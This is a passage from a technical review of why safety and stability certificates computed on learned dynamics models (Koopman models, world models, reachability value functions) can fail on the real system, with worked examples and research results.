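The first line predicts the physical state with zero error everywhere. The second line predicts the next square poorly, but a one-step loss on the physical state does not include that error. LQR gives $u = -0.022\,z_1 + 0.863\,z_2$, and the latent loop has eigenvalues 0.95 and 0.38, so the certificate holds. Nearly all of the feedback goes through the second coordinate. On the real system this coordinate is $x^2$, which is negligible near zero, so the controller does almost nothing and the deviation grows by about 7.8% per step. Starting from 0.01, the latent loop decays to 0.0027 after 30 steps, while the real state reaches 1.29.

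The two loops differ from the first step. From $x = 0.01$, the model predicts a second coordinate of −0.0008, which is impossible because that coordinate represents the square of a real number. The latent loop carries this value forward, and the recovery it predicts depends on that value. In the deployed loop, the encoder immediately replaces the value with the actual square, about +0.0001.

### Forty valid certificates on unstable systems

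Abuduweili and Liu then trained full-size models for four simulated systems that fall over without control: two versions of a cart with a pole, a cart with two poles, and an upright double pendulum. They used about 2.1 million recorded transitions per system and trained each learned method ten times on each system. All 40 standard Koopman controllers passed the stability test on their own latent models but were unstable on the simulated plant. On the cart with two poles, one model predicted a smooth recovery from a tilt of 0.6 degrees, but the simulated poles fell.

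| Controller | Single cart-poles, stable of 20 | Double cart-pole, stable of 10 | Double pendulum, stable of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Koopman | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Koopman with a penalty on latent error | 20 | 0 | 7 |
| Deep Koopman with control | 20 | 0 | 9 |
| Stable operator | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stable embedding | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural model, linearised at every step | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Tangent-matched Koopman | 20 | 10 | 10 |

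The researchers also tested each controller at 80 feedback gains between 0.05 and 4 times the original and compared the latent model's verdicts with the plant's. The verdicts matched for 14% of the pairs of standard model and gain, so reversing the latent model's verdict would have given the correct answer for the other 86%.

Prediction error was a poor indicator of whether a controller would be stable on the plant. On one of the single cart-poles, the standard models had a median error of 0.013 when predicting 14 steps ahead, and the models with a penalty on latent error had 0.012. Yet the controllers from all ten standard models were unstable on the plant, while those from all ten penalized models were stable. One-step errors did separate the two types, most clearly in the latent state, where the median was 0.53 for the standard models and 0.001 for the penalized ones. But on the double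 cart-pole, the same penalty reduced the latent error to 0.007 and still none of the controllers were stable.

Some Koopman models largely avoid this failure, and other kinds of model can also have it. Koopman models that recover the physical state through a nonlinear decoder were unstable in only 3% to 5% of cases, though they lose the fast optimisation that motivates the linear form. An ordinary neural model predicted the two harder systems better than the standard Koopman models, but only one of its 20 controllers for those systems was locally stable. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) reports a milder case on a cart-pole. Two world models each gave a cost function with its minimum near the upright position, which is enough for a planner that searches a few steps ahead. LQR also needs accurate local derivatives, and with one of the models it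 stabilised the cart-pole only in a small neighbourhood of that position.

Safety filters have the same problem. Abuduweili and Liu put a predictive filter around standard Koopman controllers on a cart-pole. When the filter predicted with the latent model, 41% of episodes broke a state limit. When it predicted with a plain linear fit to data near the target, none did. On a separate cart-pole benchmark, 72% of episodes broke a limit even with the linear fit in the filter, compared with 86% with the latent model and 96% without a filter.

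### When the certificate transfers

The condition for transfer compares two routes to the same latent state. One takes a small real step and then encodes the result. The other encodes first and then takes a model step. To first order, the difference between them is

$$\mathcal{E} = J F - A_{\rm cl}\,J .$$

If $\mathcal{E} = 0$, every eigenvalue of the real loop is also an eigenvalue of the latent loop. If $F v = \lambda v$, then $A_{\rm cl} J v = J F v = \lambda J v$, so $Jv$ is an eigenvector of $A_{\rm cl}$ with the same eigenvalue. A certificate on the latent loop then also holds for the robot, at least near the target.

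Exact agreement is rare, so the theorem also has a version with a margin. Let $d$ be the distance from $A_{\rm cl}$ to the nearest matrix that has an eigenvalue of magnitude 1. The real loop is stable whenever $\|\mathcal{E}\| < d$. For the standard models of the cart-pole, the median spectral radius of 0.987 implies a typical $d$ of at most 0.013, while the median $\|\mathcal{E}\|$ was 134, about ten thousand times larger. But a loop can be stable without meeting this condition. The models with the latent penalty typically had an $\|\mathcal{E}\|$ of about 0.2 and a $d$ of at most 0.016, yet their controllers were stable.

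The same argument without feedback explains two rows of zeros in the table. Some designers build Koopman models so that $A$ is always stable, which keeps long predictions from growing without bound. If such a model matched the real derivatives at an equilibrium that is unstable without control, every eigenvalue of $A_f$, including the one above 1, would also be an eigenvalue of $A$. This is impossible when $A$ is stable, so no model of this type can match an unstable equilibrium to first order. For a pole on a cart, the constraint amounts to predicting that the pole will not fall without control.

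The proof rules out exact matching, but some controllers built on such a model may still work, because errors in the state and input derivatives can cancel for a particular gain. The errors did not cancel in the experiments, where Abuduweili and Liu tested two published designs that are stable by construction, and neither stabilised any of its 40 systems. Both designs encode useful knowledge when the real system is stable. The same caution applies to other built-in structure, such as conservation of energy, which helps if the machine has that property.

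### Building the right derivatives in

The remedy that Abuduweili and Liu propose, Tangent-Invariant Koopman, first fits a linear model $(\hat A_f, \hat B_f)$ by least squares to logged transitions near the target, with more weight on the closer ones. It then forces the Koopman matrices to satisfy

$$A J = J \hat A_f, \qquad B = J \hat B_f$$

at every training update. The rest of $A$ stays free to learn. In the scalar example, this deletes the terms $-0.1\,z_1$ and $-0.75\,u$ from the second line, LQR moves most of the feedback to $x$ itself, and the real slope drops from 1.078 to 0.40.

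All 40 tangent-matched controllers stabilised the simulated plant, and their verdicts agreed with the plant's at every feedback strength. Strict enforcement seems essential, because 45 of 46 runs stayed unstable when the researchers only added the size of $\mathcal{E}$ to the training loss.

Near the target, the matched controller is identical to the LQR controller for the fitted linear model, so the neural network contributes nothing to local stability. The network helps farther away. When the cart had to swing the pole up from below, matched models succeeded in every run with 2 milliseconds of planning per step, compared with 50% for a linear model alone. On the double cart-pole, where the linear controller could already handle most starting states, LQR on the fitted linear model succeeded in 90% of runs and the matched model in 83%.

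A fitted linearisation also has errors, so Abuduweili and Liu add a test that bounds them from the logged data. The test requires upper bounds on the curvature of the real dynamics and on the measurement noise. If these bounds are valid, the method can also construct an ellipsoid around the target that is forward invariant under the local controller, but it doesn't guarantee safety on the way to the ellipsoid or between measurements. In the swing-up and recovery experiments, all 6,982 runs that entered such an ellipsoid stayed within limits and converged.

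These checks were empirical because the researchers estimated the curvature from data. In one group of cart-pole fits, the estimate covered the simulator's true curvature in only 80 of 100 cases. All 20 matched controllers passed the test in six of the seven data settings. In the seventh, with "high" noise on the double cart-pole, none passed, although all 20 were stable. That noise was bounded by one millionth, far below the noise of ordinary sensors. The test is cautious, but on hardware it might seldom be conclusive.

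Every experiment ran in simulation. On a four-legged robot, whose dynamics are not smooth because its feet make and break contact, the stability test was inconclusive in all 150 cases. Tangent matching did not help there either. The robot recovered from pushes in 67% of episodes with matched models and in 77% with a similar model without matching.

### The Lorenz system

Derivatives also shape motion that never settles. The Lorenz system, a three-variable caricature of convection in the atmosphere, is the standard example of chaos:

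$$\dot x = 10(y - x), \qquad \dot y = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \dot z = xy - \tfrac{8}{3} z .$$

The Lorenz system's trajectories end up on a thin, butterfly-shaped set called an attractor and keep moving over it forever. Two trajectories that start almost together soon separate, so nobody can predict the exact state far ahead. A good model should still reproduce the attractor, the share of time spent in each part of it, and the *Lyapunov exponents*, which are the average exponential rates at which small deviations grow or shrink, one for each dimension. These exponents come from multiplying the Jacobians along a trajectory.

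Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, trained a neural network on 10,000 points from a Lorenz trajectory. On 8,000 test points, the average relative error in the predicted velocity was below 5%. The true Lyapunov exponents are about 0.9, 0 and −14.5, while the network's were 0.87, 0.01 and −4.8. Its rate of chaotic separation was therefore nearly right, but its rate of contraction toward the attractor was too low by a factor of three. Some of its simulated trajectories resembled almost no real trajectory, and its long-run distribution of states was far off. Anyone who used this model to work out which states the system visits would have got the wrong set.

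The derivative error is visible in the sum of the Lyapunov exponents, which equals the average trace of the Jacobian (the sum of its diagonal entries). For the Lorenz equations, the trace is −10 − 1 − 8/3, or about −13.7, at every point, but the network's exponents add up to −3.9. The statistics were still wrong when Park and colleagues added data from outside the attractor, so the error does not seem to be due only to the lack of information about motion across a thin attractor in points that lie on it.

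What did work was *Jacobian matching*, which adds the derivative error to the loss:

$$\big\| \hat F(x) - F(x) \big\|^2 + \lambda\, \big\| d\hat F(x) - dF(x) \big\|^2 .$$

Here $F$ is the real one-step map, $dF$ is its Jacobian, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. With this loss, the third exponent was −14.54. For one network type, the distance between the real and simulated distributions of states fell from 19.0 to 0.7, though the accuracy of the predicted velocities was comparable. Training on longer predictions gave part of this benefit, because errors that pass through several steps carry some information about the Jacobian. With 50-step predictions, the third exponent reached only about −10 to −11.

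### Where Jacobian matching falls short

Park and colleagues also explain when their remedy should work. For an idealised class of chaotic systems, if a model's values and derivatives are both accurate, each trajectory it simulates stays close to some real one. But that real trajectory may be atypical, in which case the model's statistics are still wrong. They found such a case in a one-dimensional map with a finely notched graph. The true exponent was 0.32, ordinary training gave 0.58, and Jacobian matching improved this only to 0.50.

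Kang, Nguyen and Bui-Thanh (2026) note in *Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching* that correct derivatives at the training states do not determine how the derivatives change between them. In a 396-variable model of atmospheric waves, networks trained with Jacobian matching drifted into spurious high-amplitude states as the researchers increased the external forcing. They fixed this by comparing Jacobians at randomly shifted states, which on average also penalises errors in the second derivatives. Networks trained this way kept accurate long-run statistics under the stronger forcing.

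Both methods need the true Jacobian, which is the most serious obstacle to using them for safety certificates. Kang and colleagues assume a reference simulator can supply it. That suits a fast substitute for a slow weather model, but a robot with unknown dynamics has no such simulator. Ko, Giraldo and Lee (2026), in *Watch your neighbors*, make the same criticism of Park and colleagues and estimate the missing information from the data. They pick a recorded state, find its neighbours in the log, and train the model to move the whole group as the real system moved it. How the group stretches and shrinks reflects the Jacobian. They ignore the closest neighbours, whose separation is mostly measurement noise. On three chaotic systems, this made the learned Jacobians considerably more accurate, even with noisy data. The method needs many points close together in the log, which is plausible on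 an attractor but much less so at the edge of a safe set, where operators avoid going.

### Better scores, worse dynamics

Many models predict a probability distribution over the next state instead of a single next state. *The Dynamic-Probabilistic Consistency Gap in Chaotic Surrogate Modeling* (Herz, Pals and colleagues, 2026) shows that a training update can improve such a model's probabilistic score while worsening its learned dynamics or detaching the predicted uncertainty from them. This problem is called the *dynamic-probabilistic consistency gap*.

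One cause lies in the scoring formula. For a Gaussian prediction with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Omega$, the usual loss is, up to a constant,

$$\tfrac12 \log\det \Omega + \tfrac12\,(x - \mu)^{\top} \Omega^{-1} (x - \mu) .$$

The first term of the loss penalises wide predictions, and the second rewards a good fit. In a chaotic system, correct predictions several steps ahead must be wide, because the Jacobians stretch any initial uncertainty. With one variable and a slope of 2, ten steps multiply the standard deviation by 1,024. A model with a slope of 1.5 multiplies it by only 58, which lowers the first term by about 2.9. The fit term opposes this change but does not always outweigh it, and training can then shrink the Jacobians until the instability disappears from the model. Herz and colleagues call this *core collapse*. For a safety certificate, the error is in the dangerous direction,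 because small deviations that grow in the real system stay small in the model.

They name two other causes of the gap. In *noise masking*, the model treats its own errors as random noise and leaves the dynamics uncorrected. In *blind uncertainty*, the predicted spread is about right on average but does not widen where the real system is locally unstable.

The main experiment used a noisy chaotic system with 20 variables, and all versions started from the same pretrained model. Before probabilistic training, the model's error in the sum of positive Lyapunov exponents was 2.8. Training on multi-step probabilistic predictions raised it to 4.9, and the resulting dynamics no longer expanded in any direction. Trajectories simulated with the learned noise still became more realistic late in training, so testing only noisy simulations could have missed the larger error.

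The bias arises because the objective combines long predictions with an approximate, linearised covariance. Herz and colleagues stress that exact likelihood under a correct model does not have this bias. Their alternative corrects the state estimate with each new observation before scoring the next prediction, which keeps uncertainty from building up, and propagates the covariance with the model's own Jacobians. This lowered the exponent error to 0.8. They also adapted a large pretrained model to 13 other chaotic systems. Multi-step training increased the mismatch between real and simulated attractors by a median of 30%, compared with 1% for their method.

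The corrected method does not always improve the dynamics either. On the three-variable Lorenz system, where the pretrained model was already accurate, Herz and colleagues got better results when they froze the dynamics and trained only the noise.

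## How model error moves reachability boundaries

Computing a reachability value function on a learned model shifts the boundary of the safe set, so the analysis misclassifies every state between the computed boundary and the true one. The width of the gap between the two boundaries depends on the size of the model error and, often more strongly, on how the real system behaves near the boundary.

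### A bound for a fixed horizon

Start the real system $\dot x = f(x)$ and the model $\dot{\hat x} = \hat f(\hat x)$ in the same state, and suppose that the model's velocity is wrong by at most $e$ everywhere. Let $L$ be a *Lipschitz constant* of $f$, which means that the real velocities at two states differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the states. The difference between the two velocities splits into two parts:

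$$f(x) - \hat f(\hat x) = \big[f(x) - f(\hat x)\big] + \big[f(\hat x) - \hat f(\hat x)\big] .$$

If $z$ is the distance between the trajectories, the first bracket has size at most $Lz$ and the second at most $e$, so $\dot z \le Lz + e$. Multiplying by $\exp(-Lt)$ and integrating from 0 to $T$ gives a form of *Grönwall's inequality*:

$$z(T) \le \frac{e\,\big(\exp(LT) - 1\big)}{L} .$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $L = 1$, the bound is 0.017 after one time unit, 1.5 after five and 220 after ten. The same argument applies to systems with inputs, as long as both copies receive the same input signal. *Online Guaranteed Reachable Set Approximation for Systems with Changed Dynamics* (2022) uses a growth bound of this type to compute inner and outer approximations of the set of states a system can reach after its dynamics change.

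The bound carries over to the value function. Over a horizon $T$, the value is

$$V_T(x) = \sup_{u}\ \min_{0 \le t \le T} l\big(x(t)\big) ,$$

the worst margin under the best input signal. If $l$ measures distance to the unsafe set, it changes by at most $z$ when the state moves by $z$. So for each input signal the worst margins on the model and on the real system differ by at most the Grönwall bound, here called $E$, and the same holds for the best of these worst margins. A state with a model value above $E$ is safe on the real system for time $T$, and a state with a value below $-E$ is not. Only states in between can get a wrong verdict. Near the boundary, a value error of $E$ moves the zero crossing by about

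$$\text{shift} \approx \frac{E}{\|\nabla V_T\|} ,$$

the value error divided by the slope of the value function.

The cart whose modelled brakes are 10% too strong has $e = 0.1$ and $L = 1$, so the bound over one time unit is 0.17. At speed 1 the true value error is 0.045, the difference between the two stopping distances. The value falls by one for each unit of position, so the boundary also moves by 0.045. Over ten time units the bound rises to 2,200, which is correct but useless on a track of length 2, while the true error is still 0.045 because the cart has already stopped. The bound is much tighter for systems whose neighbouring trajectories converge at some rate $c$, since replacing $L$ with $-c$ in the same derivation shows that the gap never exceeds $e/c$.

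### Large trajectory errors with small boundary shifts

Even when the trajectory error really does grow exponentially, the boundary may hardly move. Take

$$\dot x = kx + d, \qquad k > 0,$$

with failure at $x \ge 10$. The velocity is zero at $x = -d/k$. A state above this point runs away toward failure and a state below it runs away in the other direction, so the boundary for all time is at $-d/k$. An error of 0.01 in $d$ moves it by $0.01/k$, which is 0.01 when $k = 1$ and 1 when $k = 0.01$.

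The trajectory errors would suggest the opposite. After ten time units, the same error in $d$ puts the predicted state off by 220 when $k = 1$, exactly the Grönwall bound, and by only 0.105 when $k = 0.01$. The slope of the value function explains the reversal. The dynamics stretch any difference between two starting states by $\exp(kT)$, so the value near the boundary changes that steeply too, and

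$$\text{shift} = \frac{e\,\big(\exp(kT) - 1\big)/k}{\exp(kT)} = \frac{e}{k}\,\big(1 - \exp(-kT)\big) .$$

A strong instability amplifies the model error and the distance from the boundary at the same exponential rate, so the growth cancels out of the boundary error. A model can therefore predict poorly over long horizons and still place the boundary well. When the instability is weak, a small bias can push the state for a long time before the distance from the boundary determines the outcome. A model can then track the state closely for ten time units and still misplace the boundary by a hundred times its velocity error.

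Model error still moves the boundary when the system has a control input. If the controller can add anything between −1 and 1 to the velocity, the boundary is at $(1-d)/k$, and an error of 0.01 in $d$ shifts it as far as losing 1% of the control authority would.

### A boundary that jumps

The shift $e/k$ has no upper limit as $k$ approaches zero, and in a nonlinear system the boundary can disappear altogether. Consider

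$$\dot x = m + x^2$$

with failure at $x \ge 1$. At $m = -0.01$ the velocity is zero at −0.1 and at 0.1. Every start below 0.1 settles at −0.1, so all these starts are safe forever. At $m = +0.01$ the velocity is at least 0.01 everywhere, and every start ends in failure. If the model has the negative value and reality the positive one, a velocity error of 0.02 produces a false safe verdict for every state below 0.1. With the values exchanged, the model condemns all of those states, although they are safe.

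The failure is slow. From −0.5, the real state needs

$$\int_{-0.5}^{1} \frac{dx}{0.01 + x^2} = 10\,(\arctan 10 + \arctan 5) \approx 28.4$$

time units to reach 1, and it spends most of them creeping past zero. After 20 time units it is at 0.07 and the model's prediction is −0.10. A test that stops there records a safe run with a margin of 0.93. Smaller errors are harder to catch this way. At $m = 0.0001$ the same trip takes 311 time units.

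The upper limit of the safe starts depends on the horizon as follows.

| Horizon | Limit on the model, $m = -0.01$ | Limit in reality, $m = +0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.051 |
| 20 | 0.103 | −0.058 |
| 30 | 0.100 | −2.4 |
| forever | 0.100 | no safe start |

For each finite horizon, the limit moves continuously with $m$, as the Grönwall bound suggests. *Solutions and Reachable Sets of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2021) proves similar continuity results for systems that combine smooth motion with sudden jumps. The discontinuity appears only when the horizon is infinite, as it is for a forward invariant set.

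In practice, engineers extend the horizon until the value function stops changing. Wang and colleagues note that it converges for many systems, because a controller that already has enough time to react rarely gains from more. In *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*, Vats, Xia and Figueroa (2026) prove that a rollout that stays safe up to a computable time will stay safe forever if every trajectory settles near a known resting point by that time and no failure state is close to that point.

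The model with $m = -0.01$ meets this condition for starts safely below 0.1. From −0.5, it comes within 0.05 of its resting point after six time units and stays there, so a rollout of that length certifies the start for all time. The real state is also in this neighbourhood at that time, at −0.097, but it passes through and leaves. The lemma is correct, but the resting point exists only in the model. An infinite-horizon certificate on a learned model often depends on a qualitative feature such as a resting point, which a small error can create or remove.

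Starting the test at zero would expose the error much sooner. After five time units, the model predicts a state of −0.046, while the real state is +0.055. This starting point works because it is where the model's margin is smallest relative to its error, and it can be found from the certificate.

### Robust safety

In the model, the interval from −0.5 to 0 is forward invariant because the velocity is +0.24 at the lower end and −0.01 at the upper end. The margin is therefore 0.01, half the model error. Comparing the margin with the error is enough to reject the certificate without a simulation.

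*Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* (Ratschan, 2017) formalizes this comparison. An *ε-solution* of a model is any trajectory whose velocity stays within $\varepsilon$ of the model's velocity at every moment. The model is *robustly safe* if, for some $\varepsilon > 0$, no ε-solution from the starting states reaches an unsafe state. Any such $\varepsilon$ is a robustness margin. If the model's velocity error is at most $\varepsilon$ wherever the real system goes, the real trajectory is itself an ε-solution, so the real system is safe for all time. This argument needs no exponential error bound or time horizon because it considers whether small pushes can drive a trajectory into the unsafe set, rather than how far two trajectories drift apart.

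The margin for model error depends on where the system starts. With $m = -0.01$, the system stays safe under any error up to 0.01 if it starts at or below zero, but only up to 0.0019 if it starts at 0.09. The margin shrinks to zero toward the edge of the largest safe set, so a certificate for the whole set transfers to the real system only if the model is perfect at the edge.

Some systems are safe with no margin. Maghenem and Ghanbarpour (2022) write in *A Converse Robust-Safety Theorem for Differential Inclusions* that "safety is not robust in nature", because a safe system can become unsafe under any perturbation, however small. In the example at $m = 0$, for instance, trajectories that start at or below zero never pass zero, but adding any positive constant to the velocity sends all of them to failure.

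Ratschan proves that robust safety also guarantees a certificate. If the safe region is bounded and the starting states lie away from the unsafe ones, every robustly safe system has a barrier function with motion strictly inward along the whole boundary. A second theorem gives a set that certifies safety forever and still tolerates errors of $\varepsilon/2$. The construction takes all states that ε-solutions reach within a long enough finite time and lets them run a little further with errors of up to $\varepsilon/2$. The theorem shows that such a time exists but doesn't give its length.

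Maghenem and Ghanbarpour drop the requirement that the safe region be bounded, but the margin may then vary from place to place. *Sufficient Conditions for Robust Safety in Differential Inclusions Using Barrier Functions* (Maghenem, Ghanbarpour and Saoud, 2022) distinguishes this from *uniform* robust safety, where one constant margin works everywhere. The difference matters for learned models because a margin that shrinks toward zero far from the origin eventually falls below any fixed error bound. If the safe region is bounded, strictly inward motion along its boundary is enough for a constant margin.

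### What an algorithm can decide

Whether an algorithm can settle reachability questions also depends on robustness. *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (Blanc, 2026) reviews the standard result that no algorithm can answer every reachability question. This is because a dynamical system can simulate a general-purpose computer and reach a given state only if the program halts.

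The construction relies on unlimited precision, and allowing for some error restores decidability in many cases. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) credits Fränzle with the classical result from 1999 that an algorithm can decide safety on a bounded domain if every system under consideration is either unsafe or still safe under some small perturbation. But the survey also cites a 2000 result by Henzinger and Raskin that major questions about hybrid systems remain undecidable even with a robustness requirement.

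Fitzsimmons and Liu (2020), in *A Necessary Condition on Chain Reachable Robustness of Dynamical Systems*, describe the limit of what is computable using the *chain reachable set*, the states that a system can reach with the help of arbitrarily small perturbations. An algorithm can compute the reachable set if these perturbations add no states beyond its edge, and earlier work that they cite showed that this condition is also necessary. The condition does not hold at $m = 0$, where a system starting at −0.5 approaches zero without passing it, but tiny perturbations can carry it past zero, after which it fails. Blanc's own theorems show that if the tolerable perturbation is not too small for the size of the problem, the reachability question needs only a polynomial amount of memory, but is as hard as any problem with that property.

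The algorithm in *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (Platzer and Qian, 2026) may be the most usable result for someone with a learned model. It takes a system of polynomial equations, a bounded horizon and a perturbation size $\delta$, and either proves robust safety or correctly reports that a perturbation of size $\delta$ breaks safety. If $\delta$ is the model's error bound, a report that safety breaks means the model is too inaccurate to certify the real system. A proof guarantees some tolerance, but that tolerance may be smaller than $\delta$. Neural network models are rarely polynomial, so the method does not apply directly to most of them.

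A system can fail the formal definition of robustness because of a trivial safety violation. Platzer and Qian give the example of an object that starts at rest at $x = 0$, accelerates at rate 1 and must keep $x \ge 0$. The object is safe, but if its velocity is too low by a constant 0.01, its position first dips to $-0.00005$. In the system $m + x^2$, an error of similar size eliminates the entire safe set. A yes-or-no test of robustness does not distinguish the two cases, so an engineer also needs to know how large the violation would be.

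### Learned safe sets against the truth

For systems with few state variables, researchers can compute the true value function on a grid and count the states that a learned value function wrongly classifies as safe or unsafe.

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) studied a simulated car that moves at 1 metre per second and must steer around an obstacle of radius 0.5 metres. They trained a world model on 2,000 trajectories of images, headings and random steering commands, then computed a value function inside that model. For comparison, they used the same method to train another value function on the true state and dynamics.

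| Value function learned from | False safe | False unsafe | Safe starts kept safe, of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state and dynamics | 1.1% | 0.8% | 246 |
| Images, through a world model | 0.3% | 2.1% | 240 |

The rates are shares of all states, about 22% of which were truly unsafe. The world-model version therefore labeled about one in 70 unsafe states as safe, and the version with perfect dynamics about one in 20. Imperfect training of the value function was enough to cause most of the dangerous errors in this comparison, even with perfect dynamics. The world model made the verdicts slightly more cautious overall, but its controller failed from more of the starting states that an exact controller could have kept safe.

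These are good results under favourable conditions. Random steering covered the whole area, and errors had little time to accumulate because the car crosses it in about two seconds. Nakamura and colleagues also limited imagined trajectories to 25 steps, or 1.25 seconds, to keep them from drifting away from the training data. A slow failure like the one in $m + x^2$ could not have occurred in this test.

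In one car experiment, with all right turns removed from the training data, the value function wrongly classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. In a similar experiment by Seo and colleagues, gaps in the data led to unsafe states being classified as safe. The direction of the error depends on what the model predicts for actions it has not seen. The safe set shrinks if the model predicts that those actions do nothing useful, and grows if it predicts that they let the car escape.

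On a real robot arm, Nakamura and colleagues trained a filter to prevent spills from an open bag of Skittles. It kept working when they changed the colour of the bag. With stiffer bags of M&M's, it failed to prevent spills for two of the varieties, intervening too late for one of them. A misplaced boundary would produce failures like these, but the researchers did not measure the boundary in this experiment. They also leave open how errors in the world model, the failure classifier and the value function combine. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) warn that a value function inherits the errors of its world model and can become overconfident.

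With less data, the dynamics model becomes the main source of error. In *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024) fitted five neural networks to 300 samples from a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 108 degrees of upright for 0.7 seconds. The safe set computed from the networks' average prediction extended beyond the true one, so it included unsafe states even over this short horizon. When the computation also allowed for disagreement between the networks, the safe set lay entirely inside the true one. A single error bound for all states, large enough to cover the regions with the largest model error, left the safe set empty.

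The same thing happened on hardware, with a small wheeled robot that carried a load and had to stay inside a rectangle. From two starts that the average model called safe, the robot left the rectangle even though it was using that model's safety controller. From two nearby starts inside the more cautious set, it stayed in. Four runs are too few to estimate a failure rate. In another run, a filter based on the textbook equations for a simple car also let the robot out, while the filter with the learned model and its allowance for error kept it in. The error in the hand-written equations had misplaced the boundary, just as the average model's error had.

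*Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) computes a safe set without fitting a model. For each recorded velocity, it bounds how much the velocity can differ at a nearby state and assumes the worst velocity within that range. If the bound is valid, the computed safe set lies inside the true one.

In high dimensions, false safe rates can mislead in the same way as average prediction error. *Contract2Reach* (2026) compares learned safe sets with reference solutions for systems of up to 40 state variables, all with known dynamics. On the largest system, a competing method assigned whole cross-sections of the state space to a single class, leaving no boundary in them. This barely changed its overall false safe rate, because those cross-sections fill a negligible part of a 40-dimensional space. Its rate was even lower than that of the paper's own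 method, which reproduced the shape of the boundary far more often. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) describes a related problem in networks that cover many arrangements of obstacles. The networks' approximation error can have either sign, so rare arrangements produce false safe states without warning.

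## Safety information lost in a learned representation

A world model predicts changes in a latent state that its encoder computes from images or other measurements. Even if these predictions are perfect, the safety verdict can be wrong because the encoder may have dropped a variable on which safety depends. More accurate dynamics can't correct this error, since the variable is missing from the representation.

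### One verdict for many physical states

An encoder $E$ maps each physical state $x$ to a latent state $z = E(x)$. The latent state usually has fewer dimensions than the physical state, so many physical states share the same latent state. The set of physical states that share a latent state $z$ is the *fiber* over $z$. A certificate that depends only on $z$ gives the same result for every state in the fiber.

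If an encoder for the braking cart with $b = 1$ keeps the position but drops the velocity, the fiber over $p = 0.6$ contains every state with that position. A cart at rest there is safe, but one moving right at speed 1 can no longer stop in time. The certificate gives both states the same label because they have the same encoding, so it is wrong for one of them.

To avoid false safe verdicts, a latent certificate $\phi$ must respect the least safe state on each fiber:

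$$\phi(z) \le \inf_{x \,:\, E(x) = z} h(x) .$$

If the cart's speed never exceeds 1, the worst case at position $p$ is $0.4 - p$, so the certificate covers positions only up to 0.4. It rejects a stationary cart at 0.85, even though that state is safe. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the latent safe set by the same rule, so one unsafe physical state excludes its latent state and every safe physical state that maps to it.

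Two successive positions are enough to recover the cart's velocity, which is why image-based world models often take more than one frame as input. But some hidden variables cannot be recovered from any sequence of latent states, however long.

### An exact model of an unsafe system

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct such a case with two variables:

$$\dot x_1 = c\,x_2 + u, \qquad \dot x_2 = -a\,x_2 + b\,x_1, \qquad h = 1 - x_1 - \ell\,x_2 .$$

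The encoder keeps only $x_1$, so $z = x_1$. Setting $c = 0$ removes the influence of $x_2$ on $x_1$, and setting $a = -1$ makes $x_2$ grow by itself. Suppose two copies of the system start at $x_1 = 0$, with $b = 1$, $\ell = 0.5$ and no input. In the first, $x_2$ starts at zero and stays there, so $h = 1$ forever. In the second, $x_2$ starts at 0.01 and grows as $0.01\,e^t$, so the true safety value is $h = 1 - 0.005\,e^t$, which falls below zero after 5.3 time units and reaches about −109 after ten.

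The latent state is zero throughout both runs. The latent model $\dot z = u$ predicts this without error, and the latent barrier $1 - z$ satisfies the barrier condition and stays at 1. No other function of $z$ would do better, because it would also have the same constant value in both runs, and no constant can be a lower bound on a quantity that falls without limit.

A monitor that uses the full history of latent states and inputs can't detect the failure either, because the two histories are identical. Cao and Bansal make a filter more conservative when the predicted latent state differs from the observed one, but here the difference is always zero. An ensemble of latent models that had all learned $\dot z = u$ would also show no disagreement. Detecting the danger requires a change to the encoder or a separate measurement.

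Mootz and colleagues base the impossibility on three properties of the hidden variable: it is unobservable from the latent state, it is unstable, and it can reduce safety without limit. Removing any one of them makes the problem easier:

- If $c$ is not zero, $x_2$ affects the motion of $x_1$, and a monitor can compute it as $(\dot z - u)/c$. With $c = 0.01$, however, this calculation multiplies any noise in $\dot z$ by 100.
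- If $a$ is positive and $x_1$ stays bounded, $x_2$ stays within a bounded range, so a margin can cover it.
- If safety depends on $\tanh(x_2)$ instead of $x_2$, the hidden variable can lower it by at most $\ell$. The certificate $1 - z - \ell$ is then valid, although $x_2$ is still hidden and still grows.

Most physical quantities have limits, so strict impossibility may be rare in practice. But a large, finite loss can still leave little to certify. With $\ell = 3$, for example, the last certificate is valid only for $x_1 \le -2$.

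Mootz and colleagues also give the example of a cart-pole whose encoder keeps the angle and angular velocity of the pole but drops the cart's position and velocity. The cart is safe while it stays on a track that extends 2 metres to each side of the centre. Two runs start with the same pole state, one with the cart at rest in the centre and the other with the cart at 1.5 metres, moving outward. Their latent histories are identical, yet the carts run off opposite ends of the track after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds. The pole's motion does not depend on where the cart is, so the latent model is just as accurate without the cart's position.

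### The fiber defect

When a certificate is possible, its guarantee depends on how much safety varies within a fiber. Choose a reference state $x_z$ on each fiber. The *fiber defect* is the largest drop in safety from that state to any other state on the fiber that the system can reach:

$$D(z) = \sup_{x} \big[\, h(x_z) - h(x) \,\big] .$$

States safer than the reference do not contribute to the defect. If safety is constant along the fiber, the defect is zero, no matter how much other information the encoder has dropped.

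Suppose the latent barrier $\phi$ satisfies its condition on the latent model and never exceeds the true safety of the reference state. Mootz and colleagues then prove that

$$h(x(t)) \;\ge\; \phi(z(t)) - D(z(t)) \;\ge\; -(\sigma + \bar D) ,$$

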